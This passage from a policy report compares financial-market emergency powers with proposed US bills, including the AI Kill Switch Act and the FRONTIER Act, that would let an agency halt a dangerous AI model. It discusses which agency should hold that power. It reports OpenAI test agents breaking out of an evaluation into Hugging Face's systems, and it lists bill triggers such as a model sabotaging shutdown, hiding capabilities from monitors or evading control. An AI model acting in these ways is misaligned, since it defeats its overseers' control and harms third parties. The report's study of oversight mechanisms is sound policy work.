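Both boards voted unanimously, but they may not have been very independent. In a memo recommending the exception, the FDIC wrote that it understood that the Federal Reserve and the treasury secretary expected to agree. A second and third approval add little protection if everyone has agreed beforehand, although each body still had to put its reasons in writing.

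The same regulators had been slow to act while the banks were open. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco gave Silicon Valley Bank seven extra months to fix a weakness in how it managed its cash, and never recommended a formal enforcement action. The FDIC did not cut Signature's overall rating until the day before the bank closed. In 2011 the GAO had warned that the rules for early intervention relied on a bank's capital, which may not fall until the bank is in serious trouble. An AI law that allowed regulators to act only after confirmed injuries could also make them act too late.

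Protecting the large depositors cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion, which it charged to 110 other banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The protection probably helped, since the GAO found that withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed within a week and stabilized the week after. But the Federal Reserve also opened an emergency lending program that Sunday, so it is hard to tell which measure calmed depositors.

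Officials have used the exception broadly even though it requires three approvals. In 2008 they used it to justify guarantees open to every bank, including healthy ones, and Congress ruled that out in 2010. *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* (Skinner 2025) argues that regulators went beyond what Congress intended again in 2023. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers," and that depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid risky banks.

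The exception governs a rescue, so orderly liquidation, which Congress created in 2010, is a closer model for a power to halt. It lets the government take over and wind up a large financial company, such as a bank's parent company, whose failure would threaten the whole system. The two boards vote as they do for the exception, but the SEC takes the FDIC's place if the company is mainly a securities firm. The treasury secretary must then make seven findings, including that no private solution could prevent the company's default, according to the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*.

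If a company objects to being taken over, the treasury secretary has to ask a federal court in Washington for permission. The court hears the case in secret and has 24 hours to decide. If it misses the deadline, the takeover goes ahead. The judge can consider only whether the secretary had a rational basis for finding that the company was a financial company and was in default or close to it. Under the U.S. Code, the company can appeal, but the takeover continues in the meantime. No secretary has used the procedure, so nobody knows how carefully a judge could review such a case in a day.

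### A European authority that steps in

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can temporarily restrict or ban a financial product throughout the EU. It can do so only if the product raises a serious concern for investors or markets, existing EU rules do not address the problem, and no national regulator has dealt with it adequately, according to ESMA's *Product Intervention*.

ESMA first used this power in 2018 to protect ordinary investors from two risky products, binary options and contracts for differences (CFDs). A binary option pays a fixed sum or nothing, depending on what happens to a price. A CFD lets an investor bet on a price with a small deposit, but the investor can lose far more than that deposit. ESMA banned the sale of binary options and capped CFD bets at 2 to 30 times the investor's own money, with lower caps for more volatile assets.

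Each measure lasted three months, and ESMA renewed both three times. The renewal reviews let it correct mistakes. At the first, it exempted some less risky binary options and allowed a shorter risk warning, because the original was too long for some advertising services. ESMA let both measures lapse in July 2019 because nearly every national regulator had adopted permanent rules by then.

ESMA (2020) reported that authorized firms had generally stopped selling binary options to ordinary investors in the EU. Average costs for CFD customers were much lower, although the share of accounts making a profit hardly changed. Some investors avoided the restrictions by asking firms to treat them as professionals, and some firms outside the EU seemed to be approaching European customers directly. Much of this evidence comes from the regulators responsible for the rules, but it shows fairly clearly that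 the temporary ban on binary options worked.

ESMA agreed on the ban in March 2018, but it did not take effect until July 2, so it was not an emergency measure. ESMA's power has also become less temporary. Since January 2022, it has had to review its measures only every six months, and after two renewals it can extend them for a year at a time, according to JD Supra.

A similar backstop could suit AI products that the EU leaves to national authorities. If the Dutch authority did nothing about a dangerous hiring tool, the AI Office could suspend the tool across the EU until national authorities acted.

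### What carries over to AI

An expiry date is the easiest feature of these emergency powers to copy. Under the SEC's limits, an emergency order that began on June 12, 2026 would have needed an extension in late June and could have lasted until about July 11, long enough to cover the repair of Fable 5. But a flaw in a model, unlike many market panics, doesn't go away by itself, so a short AI halt needs a slower procedure ready to replace it, as national rules replaced ESMA's.

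The SEC can suspend trading in one stock on its own, but it needs the president's approval to close the whole market. An AI law could also require more approvals for more serious halts. One agency could suspend a model for a few days, but other bodies would have to agree before it was permanently withdrawn. The bank failures of March 2023 show that agencies can agree quickly if each already has the staff and data. But they reached that agreement over a weekend, when the banks were shut. An AI agent could attack a hospital at any time, so the extra approvals should come after the first suspension rather than before it.

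Bank regulators also take more care than AI regulators to keep services running for customers. When Silicon Valley Bank closed, some companies could not pay their staff, and some sold their claims to uninsured deposits for 90 cents on the dollar to get cash. Even companies that banked elsewhere paid their staff late, because their payroll processors used Silicon Valley Bank. That Sunday the FDIC moved the deposits and most of the assets into a "bridge bank," a temporary bank that it ran itself. Customers transferred automatically, and the bridge bank opened on Monday morning.

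A bridge bank can keep a failed bank's services running under new management because the deposits did not make the bank dangerous, and a dollar is worth the same in any account. With AI, the service itself may be the danger, so a regulator cannot simply put someone else in charge and keep it running. Customers would have to switch to an older version or a rival's model, which might answer the same medical question differently.

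Companies could prepare for this, but they would need more than a written plan. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan for its failure in December 2022. The FDIC was still reviewing the plan when the bank closed, and had preliminarily found that it lacked a list of potential buyers and an estimate of how much cash the bank would need. A hospital that relies on a hosted model would have to test the replacement on its own work before an emergency.

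## Bills that would give an American agency the power

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* mentions no public body that detected it or helped stop it. An agency that had detected the attack could have warned both companies, but no statute clearly allowed it to order OpenAI to shut the agents down.

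On July 23, House members introduced two bills that would let an agency halt a dangerous AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. Most later proposals favor Commerce. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). No bill that would let an agency halt a model had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed.

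### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order a halt through the director of CISA. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

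The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers would fall outside the bill, although CISA would have to update these definitions every year.

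Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. Otherwise, an agency could have the authority to halt a model but no technical means of doing so. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

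California's legislature passed a bill with a similar requirement, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. The Kill Switch Act also selects systems by cost, so it is open to the same objection.

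Homeland Security could order a halt after any of these "covered incidents":

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
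- The company loses control of the system, for example because it pursues a goal nobody intended.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and operators where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which CISA would then check. Keeping the weights would give investigators evidence and allow the model to be restored, whereas the FTC's deletion orders destroyed the models.

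A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the halt would continue in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, with no overall maximum.

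The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting a model, so a company that repaired its model would still have no right to switch it back on.

### Would it have covered the incidents behind it?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the June halt of Anthropic's models, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law." Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. His office claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents, but its text may not cover either incident.

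Homeland Security can give an emergency order only if it determines that an incident "has occurred." In Anthropic's case, there was a reported bypass but no public evidence of anything resembling a covered incident. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses that phrase only in the part about what companies must be able to do, not in the part about emergency orders.

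Some covered incidents could happen well before anyone was hurt. If a model hid an ability from its monitors, Homeland Security could act that day. The bill is much weaker against misuse. If a model gave a terrorist workable instructions for spreading a disease, but did not hide anything or resist control, the department might have to wait until ten people had died.

The Hugging Face attack raises a different problem, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI described the attack as part of an internal evaluation in which it had prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking. It could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, and that the models were pursuing a goal it had given them. Also, the bill covers companies that make their technology available to others, and one of the models was unreleased.

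The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment," and that the agents left that environment when they entered another company's systems. That reading is reasonable, but the bill does not define "other structured testing," and the government should not have to argue the point during an emergency. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion once a model under test reaches the systems of anyone who has not agreed to the test.

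### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. He had five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a much more detailed procedure for halting a model than the Kill Switch Act does.

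The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A new under secretary for AI security would advise on the decision but could not block it. The power would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending." On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be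 years away. A company would probably argue for the narrower, ordinary meaning of "imminent."

Because this power covers internal use and has no exclusion for testing, Commerce could have used it against OpenAI's test agents. But it would have had to find a risk of harm on that scale, and a break-in at one company is not obviously evidence of that. Commerce could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital network.

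The secretary would start with a provisional order, which does not require a technical assessment. The secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. The SEC repeatedly reissued orders in that way to suspend trading in Canadian Javelin's shares. To keep the model offline for longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

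Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Once the company meets the conditions, the secretary must lift the order. The secretary has 14 days to answer a company that applies to have an order lifted. An order can also apply only to certain users, uses or means of access. With such an order, officials could have limited Fable 5's hacking abilities and left the rest of the model running.

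Court review is much weaker. The company can get a hearing within the department, where the secretary must produce adequate evidence and decide within 30 days. But no court can review a provisional order until a final order follows, unless the company challenges the law's constitutionality. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, so a provisional order could have halted it without a judge examining the evidence. The secretary would not have had to publish the order, although congressional committees would have received a copy within three days.

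The bill would also prevent other officials, including the president, from halting a model by other means on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to strike down such an attempt. The bill might not have stopped the June order, because Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. Commerce could claim it was worried about foreign military intelligence rather than a catastrophe, and Anthropic would have to prove otherwise.

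The largest developers would have to hire private verification organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to find dangers early. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the secretary within 72 hours. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because the verifiers can change their methods as models change. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers on the grounds that nobody yet has tests that can show a model is safe.

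That argument supports flexible testing, but it does not show that private firms should do it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories and argues that government assessments could therefore be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry. To carry them out, CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

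### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened at least $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are much like those in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

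The main difference is that Commerce would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the model. No other department or agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* concludes that Commerce would effectively become the only agency able to stop a model, though strictly it could only ask the judge to do so.

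This law would regulate Anthropic, and a rule that Commerce must first persuade a judge would probably have protected the company from the June halt. Developers could also pay the outside evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said the company had advocated them since June.

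The thresholds are weaker evidence of self-interest. The test concerns what a model could do, so officials would not have to wait for damage to occur, though TechSpot mocks the idea that $999 million in damage would not count. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures, and Politico noted that the language mirrors California law.

Requiring a judge's approval would force the government to show its evidence, which it did not do publicly in June. It would also delay the halt when a model might already be helping an attacker. A deadline like the 24 hours a court has to rule on the takeover of a failing financial company would limit the delay. A bill could instead let Commerce halt the model first and require it to justify the halt to a judge within days.

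### Approval before release

Other proposals would let the government stop a model before its public release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing program for advanced AI at the Energy Department. According to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity, developers could not deploy a covered system without meeting the program's obligations, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part in the program, but they would not have to pass its tests to deploy. The department would later recommend licensing requirements to Congress, according to the text on congress.wiki.

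In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that companies could challenge a decision in federal court and would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

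Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Independent organizations would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

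The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, could also limit how fast models' capabilities grow and require human oversight of their development, so it could slow work on a model before it was finished.

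Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are drafting the bill in the House. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, Jacobs says companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other firms. Maloy wants companies to show they have "done their homework" before a model goes into wide use. Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the text.

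Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the December proposals but object to its timetable. The emergency power would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without the new standards to judge it by, and perhaps without evaluators inside the company. An early order might rest on evidence as thin as the public evidence for the June halt.

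| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Before or after release | Review | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Mainly after | Reconsideration by the secretary; D.C. Circuit | Leaves state safety laws in place |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Both | Hearing in the department; court only after a final order | Overrides some frontier AI laws |
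| Senate draft | Undecided | Model judged unsafe | Before | Federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Potential for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Mainly before | Judge rules before the halt | Not reported |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | No approval | Before | Ordinary court review, unless the bill changes it | Leaves stronger laws in place |
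| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate one | Both | Sponsors promise due process | Leaves stronger laws in place |

### The dispute over state laws

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill would also have barred states from requiring developers to get state approval before releasing a model. State attorneys general could still have used general consumer protection laws, and could have opted in to receive some of the federal reports.

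Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork," according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A developer that releases one model nationwide has reason to want one set of rules, but a state that gave up its reporting law would depend on federal officials to notice a danger and act on it.

Critics had already made this objection to the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act came. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued in a report carried by ArcaMax that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts." In a September letter published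 by ARI (2026), Carson's group, a coalition urged senators to let the government set binding safety standards and to preserve the states' right to go further.

The critics have since become more influential. Hashim and colleagues found that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, who sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

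## Choosing the agency

The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security halt a model, while most other bills would give that power to Commerce. Both departments, like every other candidate, would do some parts of the job well and others badly.

### What the job requires

The agency needs legal authority over every firm whose help a halt may require. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as a business that has trained, or started to train, a model above the bill's threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A cloud company that only hosts the model doesn't fit that definition. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help enforce the rules by cutting off developers who break them or disabling dangerous systems. These companies can use billing and hardware records to work out how much computing power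 a customer uses and often whether it is training a large model. But they can't tell whether the customer has run a particular safety test unless they see its code and data. A cloud company could therefore carry out a halt but is badly placed to decide whether one is needed.

The agency also needs access to models and staff who can evaluate them. Ball and Frazier report that Britain's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. An agency without such testers has to trust either the developer or whoever is accusing the developer. It also needs enough testers to keep up with new models.

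The agency needs to act quickly because an AI agent can do damage within hours. It also needs to be independent, since an agency that sells, buys or promotes AI has other reasons to halt a model or leave it running. It should be able to publish its reasons, at least in summary, so that outsiders can tell whether it acted for safety or out of a grudge. It also has to judge whether a repair works, or it will either keep a safe model offline or let a dangerous one return because the developer says it is fixed.

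### Can one agency promote AI and police it?

Congress has twice tried to separate promotion from safety regulation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission both jobs for nuclear power. During the 1960s, critics said the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*.

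President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. Both opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Besides addressing the conflict of interest, the bill would bring scattered energy research together, the Senate committee said in its report.

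Devanney defends the old arrangement in *Conflict of interest yes please*, arguing that the plants the AEC approved in the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and never harmed the public. A regulator that takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for electricity does have a reason to refuse too often, and an AI agency might halt models too readily for the same reason. But those plants spent most of their working lives under the NRC, so their safety record is weak evidence about the AEC.

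The split didn't immediately change attitudes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

Congress changed the FAA much less. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, critics asked whether the agency's duty to promote aviation had compromised safety, according to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* That October, *104th Congress Public Law 264* made safety and security the agency's highest priorities. It deleted "promoting" from one clause but left "encouraging" in place. House and Senate negotiators wrote that they intended only to address "public perceptions," not to change the FAA's organization or functions. The FAA still both promotes and regulates commercial spaceflight, according to the Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA’s air traffic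 control safety conflict*.

The new wording did not keep Boeing from influencing the agency. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. It also finds that Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems. Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew on accounts from career FAA officials.

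An AI agency would run a similar risk if it relied on evaluators that developers choose and pay. Taking promotion out of its mandate would help, but the agency would also need its own testers.

### Commerce or Homeland Security

Commerce already employs CAISI's testers and the BIS officials who control chip exports. It could test a model, order a halt and check the repair without involving another department. In June it showed it could act within a day.

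Commerce also promotes American industry, and since 2025 it has run a program to sell American AI abroad. The science ministries in South Korea and Vietnam have a similar conflict of interest, because they develop the industry they regulate. Commerce's promotional work did not stop it from taking a leading American company's models offline in June, but the administration was already fighting that company. A department with commercial goals might be harsh with one developer and lenient with its rivals.

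The July FRONTIER Act would also have put the power in an oddly weak office. The commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary for AI security, but the president nominates every other under secretary of commerce and the Senate confirms them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests this was a drafting accident. An earlier draft gave most of the same duties to CAISI's director, but the July text does not mention CAISI. Congress could fix both problems by requiring Senate confirmation and moving CAISI into the new office.

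Ball and Frazier's case for voluntary testing suggests a different drawback. Developers now show CAISI their models by choice, partly to avoid blame for a later disaster. They might show less to a tester that could halt those models. Congress could make access compulsory, as the EU has, but inspectors usually learn more from engineers who want to help.

Representatives Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security. Its cyber agency, CISA, works with hospitals, utilities and local governments, so it could learn what an attack was doing and what a shutdown would disrupt. CISA also isn't responsible for promoting the AI industry.

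However, CISA is in poor shape to take on the job. It had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader from the start of Trump's term until at least June 2026, and the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center. Congress could restore the money, but CISA's staff specialize in computer security, so it would still need other experts to deal with a model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

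### Intelligence and defense bodies

Executive Order 14409 relies on the NSA to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. This is a sensible use of the agency because it knows how foreign states attack networks and can test a model against classified methods that no civilian laboratory could safely use.

The NSA would be a bad choice to issue the order. It could rarely publish its evidence, so a company would struggle to contest a halt or learn what to fix. It also breaks into foreign computers, so it has a use for the abilities it would be judging. The NSA is not free of politics either. The Brennan Center describes a politically motivated purge of the agency's leadership in 2025.

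The Defense Department has an even clearer conflict of interest. It sought fewer restrictions on Claude in its dispute with Anthropic, so it might decline to halt a model it wanted to use or punish a developer that refused its demands.

Defenders of a military role could reply that only these bodies would see some threats in time, but those bodies could still pass a warning to a civilian agency. The agency's testers would then try to reproduce the danger by methods they could describe in public.

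### Consumer protection and telecom regulators

The FTC's advantages are that it can investigate almost any company that sells to the public, publishes its complaints and orders, and neither buys nor promotes AI. But it looks for deception and unfairness. If Congress told it to halt dangerous models, it would need a new legal test and a laboratory full of new staff, which would effectively make it a different agency. It is more useful as a check on developers that lie about their safeguards.

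A telecom or cyberspace regulator can order internet providers to block a service even when the AI company ignores the regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China can do more, since it also knows the companies through registration. But a regulator that polices online content already decides what people may read, and the power to halt chatbots would extend that control. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the risk of retaliation is particularly high with a product that can create expressive content. A government could reduce that risk by having another agency make the decision and the telecom regulator only carry out the block.

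### A new AI regulator

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued early for a body with power over the most capable models, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. They doubted that companies would police themselves well enough, and suggested either a supervisory authority that could punish violations or a licensing system. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so such a regulator had some support within the industry.

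A new regulator could have the right experts and no competing mission. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

The Cato Institute expects any such agency to suffer from politics, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Capture is a serious danger because there are so few frontier developers. Agency staff would deal with the same handful of companies every week, and many could earn far more by joining one. A general regulator such as the FTC oversees more companies but would understand each model less well.

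The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, because it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work. Congress could build an AI regulator around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in a similar way, which might answer the objection that a new agency would take years to build. However, CAISI's staff have no experience of issuing orders.

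### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, Congress protected many regulators from political pressure by letting the president fire their leaders only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. Trump had fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held that the president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power. It had already let Trump dismiss members of several other agencies, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, as the ABA Journal notes.

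The ruling almost certainly applies to any American agency that could halt a model. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that, in the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. An agency that ordered a company to switch off its model would be executing such a mandate.

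The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court refused to let the president remove a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continued. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the Federal Reserve's unusual history and role. A new AI agency would have neither that history nor that role.

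*Slaughter* also left open whether Congress can protect bodies that exercise no executive power. Those bodies might include an institute that only tested models and published its findings, though the institute could fall under the rule if it had a right to demand access to models. Other countries can choose differently. EU law, for example, requires privacy regulators to be independent of their governments.

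The Court argued that when one president is in charge, voters know whom to blame. This argument has some merit here, because an elected official should answer for taking a hospital's software offline. But voters need information to judge the decision, and in June the government released neither the order nor the evidence for it.

Politics can also keep officials from halting a dangerous model, and outsiders would find that harder to detect because there would be no order to challenge. The Brennan Center cites reports that David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, helped persuade Trump to delay the executive order until it gave the government less time for testing. It adds that some AI developers had given large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. Congress could require testers to record every recommendation to halt a model and the official in charge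 to answer each one in writing.

Congress could also change how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the other party. If the president fired both minority members, the other three could not halt a model. The rule would keep one party from halting a model alone, but it would also let a president disable the agency by leaving seats empty. The Service warns that such rules could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all, so they suit permanent withdrawals better than emergencies.

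### The courts, and the case for no agency

Anthropic's draft bill would have a federal judge decide whether to stop a model. This would protect developers from political retaliation better than any agency could after *Slaughter*, because federal judges serve for life, hear both sides and publish their reasons.

A court is better suited to reviewing an agency's halt than to running one, because it has no testers and cannot act until somebody brings a case. A judge could appoint experts and rule within days, but would still have to choose between technical claims that the court could not check. Supervising a restart would be harder, because it might take weeks of repeated test attacks on the repaired model.

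Some people would go further and give no agency the power. On this view, developers know their models best and would withdraw a dangerous one to avoid paying for the damage. If they did not, a victim could ask a judge for an injunction. The Cato Institute's criticism of vetting agencies is consistent with this view, though its essay ends by asking Congress for a legal process limited to significant risks. Perez's figures also offer some support, since companies stopped more systems by their own decision than agencies did. But he also found many incidents in which someone could have stopped the system and did not.

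Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $500 million, or 5% of that, because it cannot pay more than it has. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. That would strengthen the developer's incentive to prevent disasters if a smaller accident came first.

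Victims also have to find out whom to sue, and Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it. Even when a victim knows, courts would have to decide how much care a developer owes to strangers. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability as the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but notes that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules does not specify the standard.

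Officials could still halt models without a statute written for that purpose. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the government was caught by surprise in June and had to improvise with powers designed for other things. Without such a statute, it would probably improvise again in the next emergency.

### One agency, a lead agency or joint approval

When several agencies have a stake in a halt, the law can let one decide alone, make it consult the others, or require their agreement. Extra approvals prevent mistaken halts but also block necessary ones. Suppose that each agency would approve 90% of necessary halts and 20% of mistaken ones, and that each judges independently:

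| Rule | Necessary halts that go ahead | Mistaken halts that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two agencies can act alone | 99% | 36% |
| One agency decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two agencies must agree | 81% | 4% |
| Three agencies must agree | 73% | 0.8% |

These percentages are invented, and real agencies would often share the same evidence, so extra approvals would catch fewer mistakes than the table suggests.

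**One agency alone** acts fastest, and everyone knows who is responsible. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." But nobody corrects the agency if it is wrong. In March 2019 the FAA left the 737 MAX flying for two days after China had grounded it. In June 2026 Commerce barred foreign nationals from two models over a flaw that may have been minor, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all users.

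**A lead agency that must consult** other agencies doesn't need their permission to act. The consultation can become a formality, or the agencies can become rivals. Executive Order 14409 gave Commerce only a consulting role in designing the government's tests. Ten days later, before those tests could have begun, Commerce used its own export powers to halt Anthropic's models. A law that names a lead agency therefore has to specify whether the others can still halt a model on the same grounds.

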